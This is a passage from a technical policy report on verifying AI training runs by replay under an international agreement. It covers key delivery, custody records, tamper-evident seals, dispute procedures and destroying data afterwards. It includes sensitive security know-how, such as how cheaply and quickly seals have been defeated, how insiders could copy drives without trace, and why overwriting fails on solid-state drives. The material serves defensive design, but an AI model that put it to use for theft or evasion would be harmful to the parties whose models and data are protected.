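For a site with no outside connection, Harack and colleagues suggest delivering the encrypted files and the decryption keys separately. The developer can also lock each key so that only one particular machine can open it. For a drawn segment, the procedure could be:

1. A machine on the site generates a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt data, but only the private key, which stays in the machine, can decrypt it.
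2. The developer's staff read the public key directly from the machine and take it home.
3. The developer encrypts the segment's files with a new random key and then encrypts that key with the machine's public key.
4. One courier brings the drives and another brings the encrypted key.
5. The machine decrypts the files and checks them against the Merkle root before the replay starts.

The visit in the second step prevents a thief from replacing the public key with their own. If the key arrived by e-mail, the developer could unknowingly encrypt its model with the thief's key, which would let the thief decrypt it.

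The visit doesn't help if the inspector supplied a machine whose private key it already knew. The inspector would then need only a copy of the drives and the encrypted key to read the files. The developer could add a second layer of encryption and have its own staff enter the key for that layer once the drives were inside the guarded room. In another design that Harack and colleagues describe, the gateway uses keys from both sides to encrypt everything that leaves, so neither side could read a smuggled copy alone.

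These measures protect the files in transit, but the chips must use decrypted weights during the replay. This takes about 100 hours per segment on a 1,000-chip cluster, and during that time the developer depends on the guards and the chips' own protections.

The facility also needs a way to send out the verdict. If people rather than software had to judge an unclear case, Harack and colleagues would let each of them send out one bit per judgment, possibly with a flag that both sides could see from outside the building. Because the judges would remember what they had seen, the suggested restrictions on them range from a ban of several years on working for any government or major AI company to years of living and working in isolation. Baker and colleagues mention AI auditors as an alternative, because operators could wipe the auditors' memory, but don't know when such systems will be reliable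 enough.

### Prototypes and test sites

The company Lucid Computing is installing monitoring equipment on two servers with eight H100 chips each, at a government-funded research institute in Europe, for an 18-month test project. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* (2026), the institute will choose how to attack the equipment without showing the company its plans, and the results will be public even if the equipment fails.

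The first tests will check where the chips are, what kind of work they do and which model they have loaded. Lucid Computing also intends to build replay prototypes for the institute's experts to attack. The company warns that the project is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". The 16 chips have about 1.3 TB of fast memory in total, roughly a tenth of the example's 12 TB training state. The institute is a willing host, so the project won't test whether two rivals can run a building together.

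Lucid also summarises a progress review by Amodo Design, the engineering company that is testing optical splitters. Amodo found significant progress on the algorithms for replay, but rated the security of replay servers, the physical security of sites and the checks on installed equipment as "not on track". It also found that attempts to break a replay system hadn't started. Lucid sells verification technology and so benefits from drawing attention to these gaps, but Baker and colleagues and Harack and colleagues describe much the same gaps.

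### The three arrangements on one example

The table compares the arrangements for the one-trillion-parameter example, with 30 segments drawn and about 16 TB of files per segment. The on-site room has three clusters of 1,000 chips, as in the earlier calculation, and the joint facility has one. The escrow agent holds an encrypted copy of the whole archive, and several organisations hold shares of the keys.

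| | Developer keeps the files | Escrow agent | Joint facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaving the developer's site | None | 28.9 PB during training | 0.48 PB after the draw |
| Decrypted files during a replay | 84 TB per segment | Depends on the replay site | 28 TB per segment |
| Who could steal the model | The inspector, through its cluster | A thief with the encrypted files and enough key shares | The inspector, through its cluster, or a host government that seizes the site |
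| Who could block or delay a replay | The developer, or any side whose cluster disagrees | The storage company, or enough key holders | The developer, the inspector or the host government |
| Cost of replay chips at $30,000 each | $90 million | Depends on the replay site | $30 million |
| Setup time | Cankaya aims for weeks or months | No published estimate | One to five years for partial replay, by Scher and Thiergart's estimate |
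| What someone has to destroy | Working copies in three clusters | The encrypted archive, every key share and the copies at the replay site | Working copies in one cluster, the delivery drives and their keys |

The setup times aren't directly comparable, because Cankaya's figure is a design requirement for equipment added to an existing data centre, while Scher and Thiergart's figure covers the research needed for partial replay in general. The chip costs leave out buildings, guards and networks.

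Escrow alone doesn't provide anywhere to run the replay. The agent has to send the 0.48 PB for the drawn segments to an on-site room or a joint facility, which adds that site's risks to those of escrow. The copies also exist for longer. A 1,000-chip cluster would need 125 days to replay 30 segments one after another, so a checkpoint from the first day of training could stay with the agent for 225 days, or longer if the replays started late. With a joint facility, the developer could deliver one segment at a time, and each set of copies would need to exist for about a week.

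Keeping the files with the developer suits an agreement that has to start soon, covers only a few data centres or involves data that can't legally leave the country. Its main disadvantages are that the rival's machines are in the developer's building and that the developer has many opportunities to cause delays.

A joint facility becomes more attractive as the number of data centres grows. Ten on-site rooms would need 30,000 chips, worth about $900 million. If each data centre had one 30-segment inspection a year, a shared site could do them all with about 3,400 chips in constant use, worth around $100 million. Using three clusters for every replay would roughly triple that, to about a third of the cost of separate rooms. However, the agreement would need a host that both sides accept, and one raid or security failure could expose several developers at once.

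Escrow is most useful when the inspector expects the developer to refuse to cooperate or the developer's government to leave the agreement. If refusal already counts as a violation, the inspector doesn't need the files to accuse the developer. It might still want the files so that it can learn what the developer had done or convince other countries.

### Combining the arrangements

The parties could combine these arrangements. In the design from Harack and colleagues, the developer keeps its own hardware and records, and the neutral site receives only what it needs for a test. The parties could also use on-site rooms for routine replays and reserve the joint facility for disputes, such as a segment where the clusters produce different results. A small shared site would be enough if disputes were rare. Its machines would be outside the developer's control, so the inspector would get a second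 result that didn't depend on the developer's power supply or building.

Another combination would prevent the developer from blocking replay of the selected segments by withholding files, without putting a full archive in escrow. The two sides would draw segments daily, and the developer would deposit encrypted copies of them at the joint facility, with the key shares held in several countries. With 30 segments, the site would store 0.48 PB instead of 28.9 PB. As with any draw during training, every segment would need the same independent chance of selection.

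The parties could also begin with models whose weights the developer has already published. They would replay training runs at the shared site, test the guards and keys, and measure how often honest replays fail. A leak would then expose little more than the optimizer values and training data, if the developer hadn't published those too. Baker found a similar pattern in nuclear arms control, where states accepted limited inspections before more intrusive ones. Harack and colleagues suggest something similar for computing power, with each country gradually moving its AI chips to neutral sites in step with the others. A country that left the agreement would then risk losing those chips, which would give it another reason to stay.

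## Custody records and tamper-evident seals

Escrow and a joint facility both require the developer's files to leave its premises, and even an on-site replay moves them from the archive to another room. The two sides will want to know who held the files at each moment and whether anyone opened the container on the way. They can keep a custody record of every holder, with times and places, and close the container with a tamper-evident seal, which is meant to show whether anyone has opened it.

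Seals add less protection to encrypted files than to most cargo, because a hash already reveals a substituted or damaged file and a thief who copies the drives can't read them without the key. A broken seal is a sign that somebody may have copied the encrypted files, which is useful only if it is discovered before the developer releases the key.

### Moving one training state

Suppose the draw has selected segment 1,417 of the example run, and the developer must send the 12 TB starting state to a joint facility. The file fits on four solid-state drives of 4 TB, each carrying 3 TB. If each drive reads and writes one gigabyte per second, filling or reading all four at once takes 50 minutes. The transfer could go as follows:

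1. The developer's staff copy the training state from the archive to a workstation with no network connection, while an officer from the inspector's side watches.
2. The workstation hashes the copy with its salt and checks the result against the Merkle root, so that a wrong file doesn't leave the building.
3. It encrypts the copy with a new random key, writes a quarter of the result to each drive, reads the drives back, and hashes the whole encrypted file and each quarter.
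4. The staff note the drives' serial numbers and pack them in a numbered case.
5. Each side fits its own seal to the case, and both photograph the two seals.
6. The developer's officer hands the case to two couriers, one from each side, and all three sign for it.
7. The couriers keep the case in sight and record any unplanned stop.
8. Officers at the site compare the numbers on the case and seals with the record before they accept it.
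9. Trained examiners from both sides compare the seals with the photographs, then cut them in front of a camera.
10. An isolated machine reads the drives and hashes the encrypted file again.
11. If the hashes agree, the developer releases the key. The machine decrypts the file and checks it against the Merkle root.

The two sides add a signed entry to the log at the time of every handover and check. The 40 GB data shard and the 4 TB of declared end weights go through the same steps with their own keys.

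Withholding the decryption key until the examiners have checked the seals is the most valuable precaution here. If they find a broken seal, the developer can destroy that key and send a fresh copy encrypted under a new one, and anything a thief copied stays unreadable.

Border crossings need a special arrangement, because a customs officer who opened the case would break the seals. The parties could send the case as a diplomatic bag, which other states may not open or detain under the Vienna Convention of 1961.

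### A specimen record

The record below is invented. It begins with facts that stay the same throughout the transfer:

- Item: starting training state of segment 1,417, 12 TB
- Reason for transfer: selected in the random draw
- Place in the Merkle tree: file 2,833
- Drives: four, with serial numbers ending in 071, 072, 073 and 074
- Hash of the encrypted file: 7c1e…
- Key: number K-1417, held by the developer

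The entries follow. Only the first four characters of each hash appear.

| Entry | Time (UTC) | Event | Holder afterwards | Seals | Hash of encrypted file | Hash of previous entry | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 1, 09:10 | File encrypted, written and read back | Developer | None yet | 7c1e | None | Developer, inspector |
| 2 | Day 1, 09:40 | Case closed | Developer | D-412 and I-877 fitted | Not read | a93f | Developer, inspector |
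| 3 | Day 1, 10:05 | Case handed over | Couriers | Intact | Not read | 51d0 | Developer, both couriers |
| 4 | Day 1, 17:20 | Case accepted at site | Site officers | Numbers match | Not read | e8b2 | Both couriers, site officers |
| 5 | Day 1, 17:45 | Seals examined and cut | Site officers | Match photographs | Not read | 0c67 | Both examiners |
| 6 | Day 1, 18:50 | Drives read | Site officers | Removed | 7c1e, matches | d41a | Both operators |

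The record stays open until someone enters the destruction of the copy. Faults would appear in it in different places:

| What happened | What a reader of the record would find |
|---|---|
| The couriers left the case unattended overnight | Entry 4 is dated Day 2, and nobody has signed for the extra hours |
| Someone swapped a drive | Entry 6 lists a serial number ending in 091 instead of 073 |
| Someone opened the case and fitted a copy of a seal | Entry 5 reports a difference from the photographs, if the examiners notice it |
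| The contents of a drive changed | Entry 6 has the hash 2b90 instead of 7c1e |
| Someone deleted entry 3 | Entry 4 refers to the hash e8b2, which belongs to no remaining entry |

A wrong hash in entry 6 doesn't identify the person responsible, because nobody read the drives between entries 1 and 6 and the change could have happened while any holder in between had them. The hashes of the four quarters would at least show which drive to examine.

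### A log that is hard to rewrite

Each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so the entries form a chain:

hash of entry n = H(entry n ‖ hash of entry n − 1)

If a site officer changes the arrival time in entry 4 to hide four missing hours, the entry's hash no longer matches the one recorded in entry 5. Correcting entry 5 changes its hash too, so the officer would have to correct every later entry in the log. All the changed entries would also need new signatures, including those of the other side's staff, whose signing keys the officer doesn't have.

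Each party keeps its own copy of the log. The two parties can check that their copies agree by comparing only the last hash, which is 32 bytes long. They should do this every day, because a log with its last entries removed is still a valid chain, and they can't detect the loss by checking one copy alone.

An outside witness is useful if people on both sides conspire to rewrite the log. The cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linked records of this kind in 1991, and from 1995 a company they founded printed a hash each week in the classified pages of *The New York Times*. To change an old record undetected, someone would have had to alter every library's copy of the newspaper. For replay, the witness who stores the Merkle roots could also store the latest log hash.

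Someone could use the log to smuggle secrets out of a replay site. In Cankaya's design, the devices that hash network traffic don't send timestamps, because the last digits of a time could hide a message. A log kept inside a replay site needs similar precautions. Officers could round times to five minutes and choose events from a fixed list instead of writing remarks.

Signatures and hashes preserve what people entered, whether or not it was true. An officer who signs "seals intact" without checking them creates a false entry that nobody can alter afterwards.

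### Copies that leave no trace

The specimen record would look the same if an authorised person had copied the file, because copying doesn't change the hash in entry 6. The operators could make the copy during the 50 minutes when they read the drives to compute the hash, and the times in the log would look normal.

Solid-state drives usually count how much data they have sent. In the specimen transfer, the operators read all four drives in full twice, once before the case leaves and once at the site. The counts should add up to 24 TB, and a total of 36 TB would suggest that someone had read them a third time. But an insider could evade this check by altering the drive's firmware or copying the file from the workstation's memory. The key is even easier to take, because it is only 32 bytes long and would fit on a slip of paper.

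Investigators may learn little from a record, as Edward Snowden's case shows. He was a contractor with authorised access to the US National Security Agency's systems, and he copied many secret documents. Months after he left in 2013, officials told *The New York Times* that they might never know everything he had taken.

The record can still narrow down the suspects after a leak. In the specimen, the couriers had the encrypted file but never the key, and the developer's staff had both. Preventing the copy requires other measures, such as machines without usable ports, two people present at every step, and searches at the exit.

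### Custody in digital forensics

Police forces and courts have handled digital evidence for decades, and most of the steps above come from their practice. An examiner connects a seized disk through a write blocker, a device that lets a computer read the disk but not change it. The examiner copies the whole disk, hashes both the original and the copy, and works only on the copy. Anyone who doubts the analysis can repeat it from the original.

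A 2006 guide from the American standards agency NIST calls for a log of everyone who had physical custody of the evidence, what they did and when. The international standard ISO/IEC 27037, from 2012, sets a minimum for such records: an identifier for the item, who accessed it, when and where, who checked it in and out, the reason, and any unavoidable changes with the name of the person responsible. The specimen record has the same fields and adds seals, a second signature and the chain of hashes.

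Forensic standards are much less help with secrecy. Examiners make working copies freely, and a defendant's expert usually gets one too, because the standards are mainly meant to show that evidence is genuine. In a replay, there should be as few copies as possible. The files are also easier to authenticate than a seized disk, since the developer committed to them during training. A checkpoint that matches its commitment is the right file, even if it was out of custody for a week. The concern with a gap in a replay's custody record is therefore theft, rather than authenticity as in a criminal case. American courts generally let a jury decide how much weight to give evidence with a gap in its custody, unless the gap is serious.

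### Samples under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides a closer parallel to inspections between suspicious governments. Its rules for samples are in an annex on verification:

- Inspectors should analyse samples on site where possible.
- The inspected state may keep part of every sample or take a duplicate.
- If samples leave the site, at least two designated laboratories must analyse them.
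- The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty, is responsible for the security and confidentiality of the samples.
- The laboratories return whatever they don't use.

The laboratories must pass regular proficiency tests to stay on the OPCW's list. The OPCW also sends them control samples, some clean and some containing a known chemical, to check for false positives and false negatives.

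OPCW inspectors used these procedures after the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018. They collected their own samples and received portions of the British investigators' samples. The designated laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent. Russia's foreign minister then announced that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different chemical, BZ. The OPCW replied that a precursor of BZ had been in a control sample it had prepared. Its records allowed it to explain the result, though Russia continued to reject the finding.

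A replay could borrow several of these ideas. The developer already keeps a duplicate in its archive, and the three clusters in Cankaya's auditing room act as separate laboratories. Control samples would also help. The parties could take a model whose weights and training records are public, falsify some of its segments, and mix these with genuine segments in the queue. If a site passed a false control or failed a genuine one, the parties would learn that it had a fault without risking anyone's secrets.

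The OPCW has also had to use samples whose full chain of custody it couldn't verify. In 2017 its investigators couldn't safely reach the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun after a nerve agent attack, and accepted some samples collected by others. They therefore gave more weight to evidence they had seen gathered, such as tissue samples from autopsies they attended. Investigators can't check a soil sample against a hash of the original, as they could with a checkpoint file.

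Copying a checkpoint leaves all 12 TB on the drives, so unlike taking some of a chemical sample, it can't be detected by checking how much is left.

### How seals work

Johnston and Warner (2010), in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, distinguish locks, which delay or discourage entry, from seals, which leave evidence of it. Defeating a seal means opening it and closing it again, with the original or a counterfeit, without anyone noticing. Tearing it off does not defeat it, because the next inspector will see that it is missing or damaged. Every seal therefore needs an identifying feature and someone to inspect it.

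A serial number alone is a weak identifier because a forger can print the same number on another seal. Stronger designs use random features that are hard to reproduce. The IAEA, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, numbers its metal cap seals and also records unique markings on their inner surfaces before inspectors take them into the field. At the next inspection, the inspector replaces the seal and sends the old one to headquarters, where staff compare its markings with the record.

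The COBRA seal contains a cable with many glass fibres. Closing the seal cuts some of them at random, so light shone through the cable makes a pattern unique to that seal. An inspector photographs the pattern at installation and compares it with a new image later. Some chips have a comparable fingerprint, called a physically unclonable function, which comes from tiny manufacturing differences that are hard to copy. A drive or replay machine with such a chip could help show that it is the same device the parties sealed.

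Checkpoint transfers need seals that inspectors can check on the spot. If inspectors had to send a metal cap to a distant laboratory, the replay site would either wait for the result or decrypt the file without it. The IAEA Bulletin (2022) describes a newer "field verifiable" passive seal that would suit these transfers better.

### Seals and cameras together

The IAEA calls its method containment and surveillance. Inspectors count or measure nuclear material, then seal the container, put it under a camera, or both. Baker explains that if neither the seal nor the camera shows any access by the next visit, the agency can conclude that its earlier count is still correct. This lets inspectors visit stored material less often, which saves money. They also protect the equipment by sealing the cameras, authenticating the recorded data and testing instruments against known materials.

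The IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras in 2025, according to a video at its 2026 safeguards symposium reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

An escrow agent could store encrypted drives under the same arrangement. Hashes already reveal changes to the contents, so the cameras would mainly catch someone taking drives away to copy them. Seals and cameras matter more on the replay machines, because a hash can't reveal a transmitter soldered inside a server. The parties have the best chance of noticing one when they open the cabinet.

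A seal can show tampering only if inspectors are able to examine it. Inspectors had sealed some of Iran's uranium before Israel and the United States bombed the country's nuclear sites in June 2025. A year later, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said the first goal of any visit would be to check whether the seals were intact and whether material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). By mid-November 2026, Iran still hadn't let inspectors return to the bombed sites (Cyprus Mail, 2026, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant*).

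Anna Erickson of the Georgia Institute of Technology calls the result of such an interruption a loss of "continuity of the knowledge". Her example is North Korea, where there are no seals or cameras and outsiders depend on satellite images, traces of radioactive gas and seismic data. Nuclear inspectors who return can count the material again. But nobody can count the copies of a checkpoint after an unwatched month, so the parties would have to assume that someone had copied it.

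### How well seals resist attack

The physicist Roger Johnston led teams that tested seals at two American nuclear laboratories, Los Alamos and then Argonne. In an early study, *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia reported that they had learned to defeat all 94 seals they examined. The later results cover 244 seals, from simple mechanical devices to electronic ones, and the most expensive cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. According to Johnston and Warner, over half were in use for critical purposes, and 19% had a role in nuclear safeguards.

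The table gives the results for the fastest attack on each of the 244 seals, by one well-practised person using simple tools.

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same type | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

Johnston (2006) calculated in *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* that each extra dollar spent on a seal added only about 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat it. The team had access to a weapons laboratory's advanced equipment but did not need it to defeat any of the seals.

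Only 7% of the 393 attacks went through strict blind tests with the seals' actual users or inspectors. Another 7% were tested informally, and in 52% of cases a demonstration or briefing convinced the users that the attack would work. The researchers judged the remaining 34% from their own experience. The times also assume that the attacker has practised and can reach the seal undisturbed. An attacker would struggle to get 43 seconds alone with a case that sat between two couriers from rival governments. The tests are also about 20 years old, so they don't show how today's best seals would perform.

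Inspectors often missed tampering. In a separate test in 2006, a college student on Johnston's team tampered with packages using simple methods, and 71 specialists in tamper detection tried to identify which ones. Their results were statistically the same as guessing.

*Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* (Johnston, 2006) concludes that no seal is undefeatable and that makers and users greatly overestimate the security of their seals, but it doesn't conclude that seals are useless. According to Johnston, 60% of the attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures, most of them changes in how people install and inspect the seals, and another 27% had feasible but harder ones. Inspectors need to know how attackers defeat their particular seal, examine attacked samples, and practise.

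Johnston and Warner extend this to a seal's whole life, from manufacture and storage to disposal. A thief who steals unused seals from a supply room doesn't need to defeat one in the field. The two parties in a replay inspection should therefore each buy, store and examine their own seals. The case in the specimen has one seal from each party, so a thief would have to defeat both.

Johnston's teams also proposed an "anti-evidence" seal. A conventional seal has to keep the evidence of an opening until someone looks, and a thief can repair the damage or fit a counterfeit. An anti-evidence seal stores a secret and erases it when someone opens the container, so a missing secret alerts the inspector and the thief has nothing to repair. The researchers built around two dozen prototypes, but they list unsolved problems such as battery life, false alarms and control of the secrets, and note that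 hardly anyone was interested in better seals.

A drive case could apply the same principle by holding part of the encryption key and erasing it when opened, so that a thief could not read the drives. A false alarm would do little harm, because the developer could send the file again.

### Seals in the AI designs

Designers of AI verification systems have accepted that seals can fail. Cankaya wants cameras and guards around the auditing room as well as seals. He is just as cautious about physically unclonable functions and signing keys inside hardware, and doesn't allow any of them to be the only defence.

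In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose enclosing an AI chip together with a small processor that checks what the chip is doing. For checking past work, they consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient if nobody can tamper with a large number of devices undetected. For a rule about future work, the enclosure would have to disable the chip permanently when someone opens it, because evidence of tampering doesn't deter a government that is openly breaking an agreement.

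The argument from large numbers fits a rule on total computing, since a cheater would have to alter thousands of chips. It doesn't apply to the custody of checkpoints, where a thief needs to open only one case or server to obtain the model. Protecting checkpoints therefore has to rely more on encryption and guards.

### When a seal is broken or a hash is wrong

A mismatch alone is not enough to determine its cause. Cankaya warns against acting on ambiguous technical evidence, citing the confident but wrong assessments of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

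If a file may have been tampered with in transit, the developer can start by sending a new copy, because it still has the original and the new copy can be checked against the commitment.

| Seals | Hash of encrypted file | Possible explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Matches | Normal transfer | Release the key |
| Broken or doubtful | Matches | Accident, or someone copied the encrypted file | Destroy the key, send a new copy under a new key and check the journey |
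| Intact | Differs | Faulty drive, or someone defeated the seals | Read the drives again, then send a new copy and examine the old drives and seals |
| Broken or doubtful | Differs | Damage or interference on the way | Destroy the key, send a new copy and investigate the journey |

None of these outcomes should count as a violation by itself. The serious case is when the developer cannot produce any copy that matches the commitment.

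The parties can often infer the cause by comparing the damaged file with the new copy. A difference in a few blocks out of three billion suggests a hardware error, and damage to one whole quarter of the file suggests a drive fault. Differences throughout the file mean that someone sent another file or used another key. The parties can compare the encrypted files, as long as the developer encrypts a test copy with the old key inside the isolated room.

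The parties can use published error rates to estimate how many faults to expect. Makers of data-centre hard drives typically promise no more than one unrecoverable error per 10¹⁵ bits read. A 12 TB file has 9.6 × 10¹³ bits, so at that rate about 9% of transfers would have at least one error. Thirty transfers would have almost three errors on average, and the chance of eight or more would be less than 1%. Makers of data-centre solid-state drives often promise no more than one error per 10¹⁷ bits. At that rate, the chance of two or more errors in 30 transfers would be about 1 in 2,500, so the parties can set a much stricter limit when they use these drives.

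Suppose the developer has reported failed disks throughout the run, at a rate of about one checkpoint in 1,000. If an inspector then draws 30 checkpoints and finds two missing, disk failures at that rate would cause this in fewer than one in 2,000 inspections. Faults that cluster around one courier, route or officer also deserve attention.

### A ladder of further disclosure

If a new copy doesn't settle the matter, the parties need steps that they agreed before the first inspection, when neither knew which side would benefit. Each step should reveal a little more, with a deadline:

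1. Within a day, both sides exchange their copies of the log and their photographs of the seals.
2. Within three days, they share camera recordings from the journey and question the couriers and officers.
3. Within a week, a joint laboratory takes apart the seals and reads the drives' error records. It has the encrypted data but no key.
4. Within two weeks, the developer produces the neighbouring checkpoints, and the replay site checks the segments around the disputed one.
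5. If the cause is still unknown, the inspectors report the segment as unverified.

The wider investigation that Baker and colleagues outline, which could extend to reading the developer's code, would start only after that. The laboratory work exposes no secrets, so it comes before any extra replay.

The last step needs its own verdict, because "compliant" and "violation" would both be guesses. The IAEA uses such a category. In January 2026 it told Iran that without declarations and access it "would not be able to conclude that there had been no diversion" of nuclear material (IAEA 2026). Baker notes that the IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council without proof of diversion, because it cannot verify compliance. In practice it seems to save such reports for cases with fairly clear evidence of serious violations. A replay agreement would have to specify how many unverified segments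 count as a failed inspection. Otherwise a cheater could use the category to avoid a finding of violation.

### How many faults to tolerate

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) applies to AI a standard proposed by Paul Nitze, a senior American arms control negotiator. Under this standard, verification has to detect any militarily significant breach early enough for the other side to respond and deny the cheater its benefit, but it doesn't have to catch every breach. A fault limit should pass the same test, so the parties have to ask what a developer could hide within it.

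Generous limits on lost files make falsification harder to detect. In the earlier example, a developer falsifies 24 of 2,400 segments and the inspector draws 300. The developer's chance of escaping detection rises quickly if it can explain away some of the false segments as lost files.

| Unresolved failures excused | Chance that the developer escapes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 41% |
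| 3 | 65% |

Even an agreement that excused only three lost files out of 300 would give a cheater better than even odds. The parties can avoid most of this problem by separating faults that a new copy can fix from permanent losses. They could allow a few fixable faults, with a limit based on the drives' error rates so that neither side can use accidents to cause delay or send hidden signals. The limit on permanent losses could be close to zero if the developer has a way to recover from an honest one.

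If the file for checkpoint 1,417 is unreadable, the replay can start from checkpoint 1,416 and run through two segments to checkpoint 1,418. This takes about 100 extra hours on a cluster of 1,000 chips, and the parties would need to set a tolerance for the longer run because small differences have more time to grow. The developer would gain nothing by losing a checkpoint next to a false segment, because the longer replay would cover that segment too.

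A lost data shard has no such substitute, because the replay can't run without it. But all the shards in the example take up only 96 TB, and a second copy would fit on four hard drives costing about €2,000, so a developer would have little excuse for having kept neither copy.

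## Destroying the copies after replay

The custody record for segment 1,417 ends when the two sides destroy the copy that the couriers brought. By then, the delivery drives hold only part of the data that must be destroyed, because the replay has also loaded the training state into the memory of about a thousand chips and produced a new end state as secret as the developer's own. Published replay designs cover destruction only briefly, so most of the evidence comes from storage security and from legal cases about deleted data.

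### Where copies remain

The table lists the places where a replay of one segment could leave secret data.

| Place | What it may hold | Keeps it without power? |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery drives | 16 TB of encrypted files | Yes |
| Memory on the AI chips | Weights and optimizer values, including the recomputed end state | Briefly |
| The servers' ordinary memory | Decrypted files on their way to the chips, and the keys | Briefly |
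| Processor caches | Fragments of weights, data and keys | Briefly |
| Network cards and switches | Passing data, plus settings and logs | Only settings and logs |
| Saved progress | Up to 12 TB for each save | Yes, if it is on a drive |
| Logs and crash reports | Error messages, samples of the data or a program's whole memory | Yes |
| Backups | Automatic copies of any of these | Yes |

The recomputed end state is the easiest item to overlook. The developer never committed to it, so its hash isn't in the Merkle tree, and it wouldn't appear on a list of files that arrived at the site. The operator should enter it in the custody log as a new item as soon as the replay finishes.

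Some devices store data in places their owners don't know about. For example, a server usually contains a small management computer with its own flash memory. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* cites memory hidden behind a device's firmware as one reason wiping a whole server rack may be impractical. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* lists the memory in network switches as an unsolved problem.

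Manufacturers often supply a "statement of volatility", which lists the parts of a device that can hold sensitive data. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) suggests using these statements when choosing equipment, but warns that manufacturers describe the details differently. In a replay inspection, each side could check the statement against a dismantled device of the same model.

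Memory that needs power can stay readable for a short time after the power goes off. In 2008, a Princeton-led team recovered encryption keys from laptops they had just switched off. The data normally faded within seconds, but cooling the memory chips kept the data readable for minutes. The memory on an AI chip uses the same basic technology, though it sits in the same package as the processor and is harder to remove quickly.

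A program can also leave data in memory while the power stays on. In 2024 the security company Trail of Bits showed that a program on some AMD, Apple and Qualcomm graphics chips could read what another program had left in a small working memory. The researchers collected enough data on one AMD card to reconstruct a chatbot's answers. Operators of a replay site therefore have to overwrite the memory themselves between segments.

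### The standard categories

In engineering, sanitisation means removing data from a storage device. The main American standard is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, whose second revision came out in September 2025. For most techniques, it refers readers to the industry standard IEEE 2883 or to National Security Agency (NSA) specifications, and it gives detailed guidance only on cryptographic erasure. The July draft of this revision, by Chandramouli and Hibbard, divides sanitisation methods into three categories.

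| Category | Typical method | Protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwriting everything that a user can reach, or a factory reset | Someone reading the drive through its normal connection |
| Purge | A dedicated erase command or cryptographic erasure | Laboratory recovery, while leaving the drive potentially reusable |
| Destroy | Melting, burning or disintegrating the drive | Laboratory recovery, and any further use of the drive |

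The draft assumes that a national government has the best laboratory techniques available for recovering data. Clearing a drive would therefore not be enough for a replay between rival states, and the parties would have to purge or destroy anything that had held readable files.

### Why overwriting fails on solid-state drives

Overwriting works well on ordinary hard drives, which write new data on top of the old. Older rules called for many passes with different patterns, up to 39 in some cases. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against repeated passes because they add very little protection.

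Solid-state drives use flash memory, which stores data in pages grouped into blocks. A drive can write a single page but can erase only a whole block, and it normally can't write new data over an old page. When a computer overwrites a file, the drive does the following:

1. It writes the new version to empty pages somewhere else.
2. It changes its internal map so that the file's address leads to the new pages.
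3. It marks the old pages as out of date, but leaves their contents in place.
4. It erases the old block later, when it needs the space.

Flash drives delay erasing old pages because erasing wears out the flash. They also contain spare blocks beyond their advertised capacity, which replace worn-out blocks and make writing faster. A computer can send data only to addresses on the drive's map, so overwriting software cannot target an old page in a spare block.

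Flash drives make further copies during routine maintenance. Before erasing a block, a drive copies the pages still in use to another block. Ahn and Lee (2019) point out in *Schemes for Privacy Data Destruction in a NAND Flash Memory* that both blocks then hold the same data until the erasure, and that the drive's address map lists only one of the copies.

In 2011, Wei, Grupp and colleagues filled solid-state drives with a recognisable pattern, tried to erase it, then took the drives apart and read the flash chips directly (*Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*). The drives had 6% to 25% more flash than advertised, which on a 4 TB drive would be 240 GB to 1 TB. After saving 1,000 small files on one drive, they found up to 16 old copies of some of them. Their equipment for reading the chips cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler version would cost $200.

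| Method tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Built-in erase command, on the seven drives where they could check it | Worked reliably on four |
| Overwriting the whole drive | Two passes were usually enough, but one drive still held about 1% of the data after 20 |
| Overwriting single files, with 13 published procedures | No procedure worked in every case, and some left most of the file |
| Overwriting one drive's free space 100 times | 79% to 87% of the deleted data remained |
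| Exposing seven flash chips to a strong magnetic field | All the data remained |

The built-in erase command should be the best of these methods, because the maker knows where the spare blocks are, but it failed on three drives. One reported success while keeping all of its data, and a computer could still open its files. The other two reported the failures, and erased properly only if their firmware had recently restarted.

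These drives are now 15 years old, and the industry has since introduced better erase commands, but some of the underlying problems remain. Ahn and Lee (2022), in *Security of IoT Device*, argue that TRIM, the command a computer uses to tell a drive that it no longer needs certain pages, often doesn't lead to prompt erasure. They also discuss scrubbing, a method Wei and colleagues developed for single files. Scrubbing changes the remaining 1s in an old page to 0s, so the drive can overwrite one page without erasing its whole block. In 2020 another group showed that data could be partly recovered from scrubbed pages.

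The parties in a replay inspection could use the 2011 test. They would buy the drives in one batch, pick some at random, fill them with a known pattern, run the erase command and read the chips. This would have caught the drive that falsely reported success, but it destroys each drive tested and can only show that the command works on that model and firmware version.

### Cryptographic erasure

If a file is stored only in encrypted form, destroying the key makes every copy unreadable, including backups, old copies and data left in spare blocks. This takes a fraction of a second, whatever the file's size. For the 12 TB training state, it means destroying a single 32-byte key.

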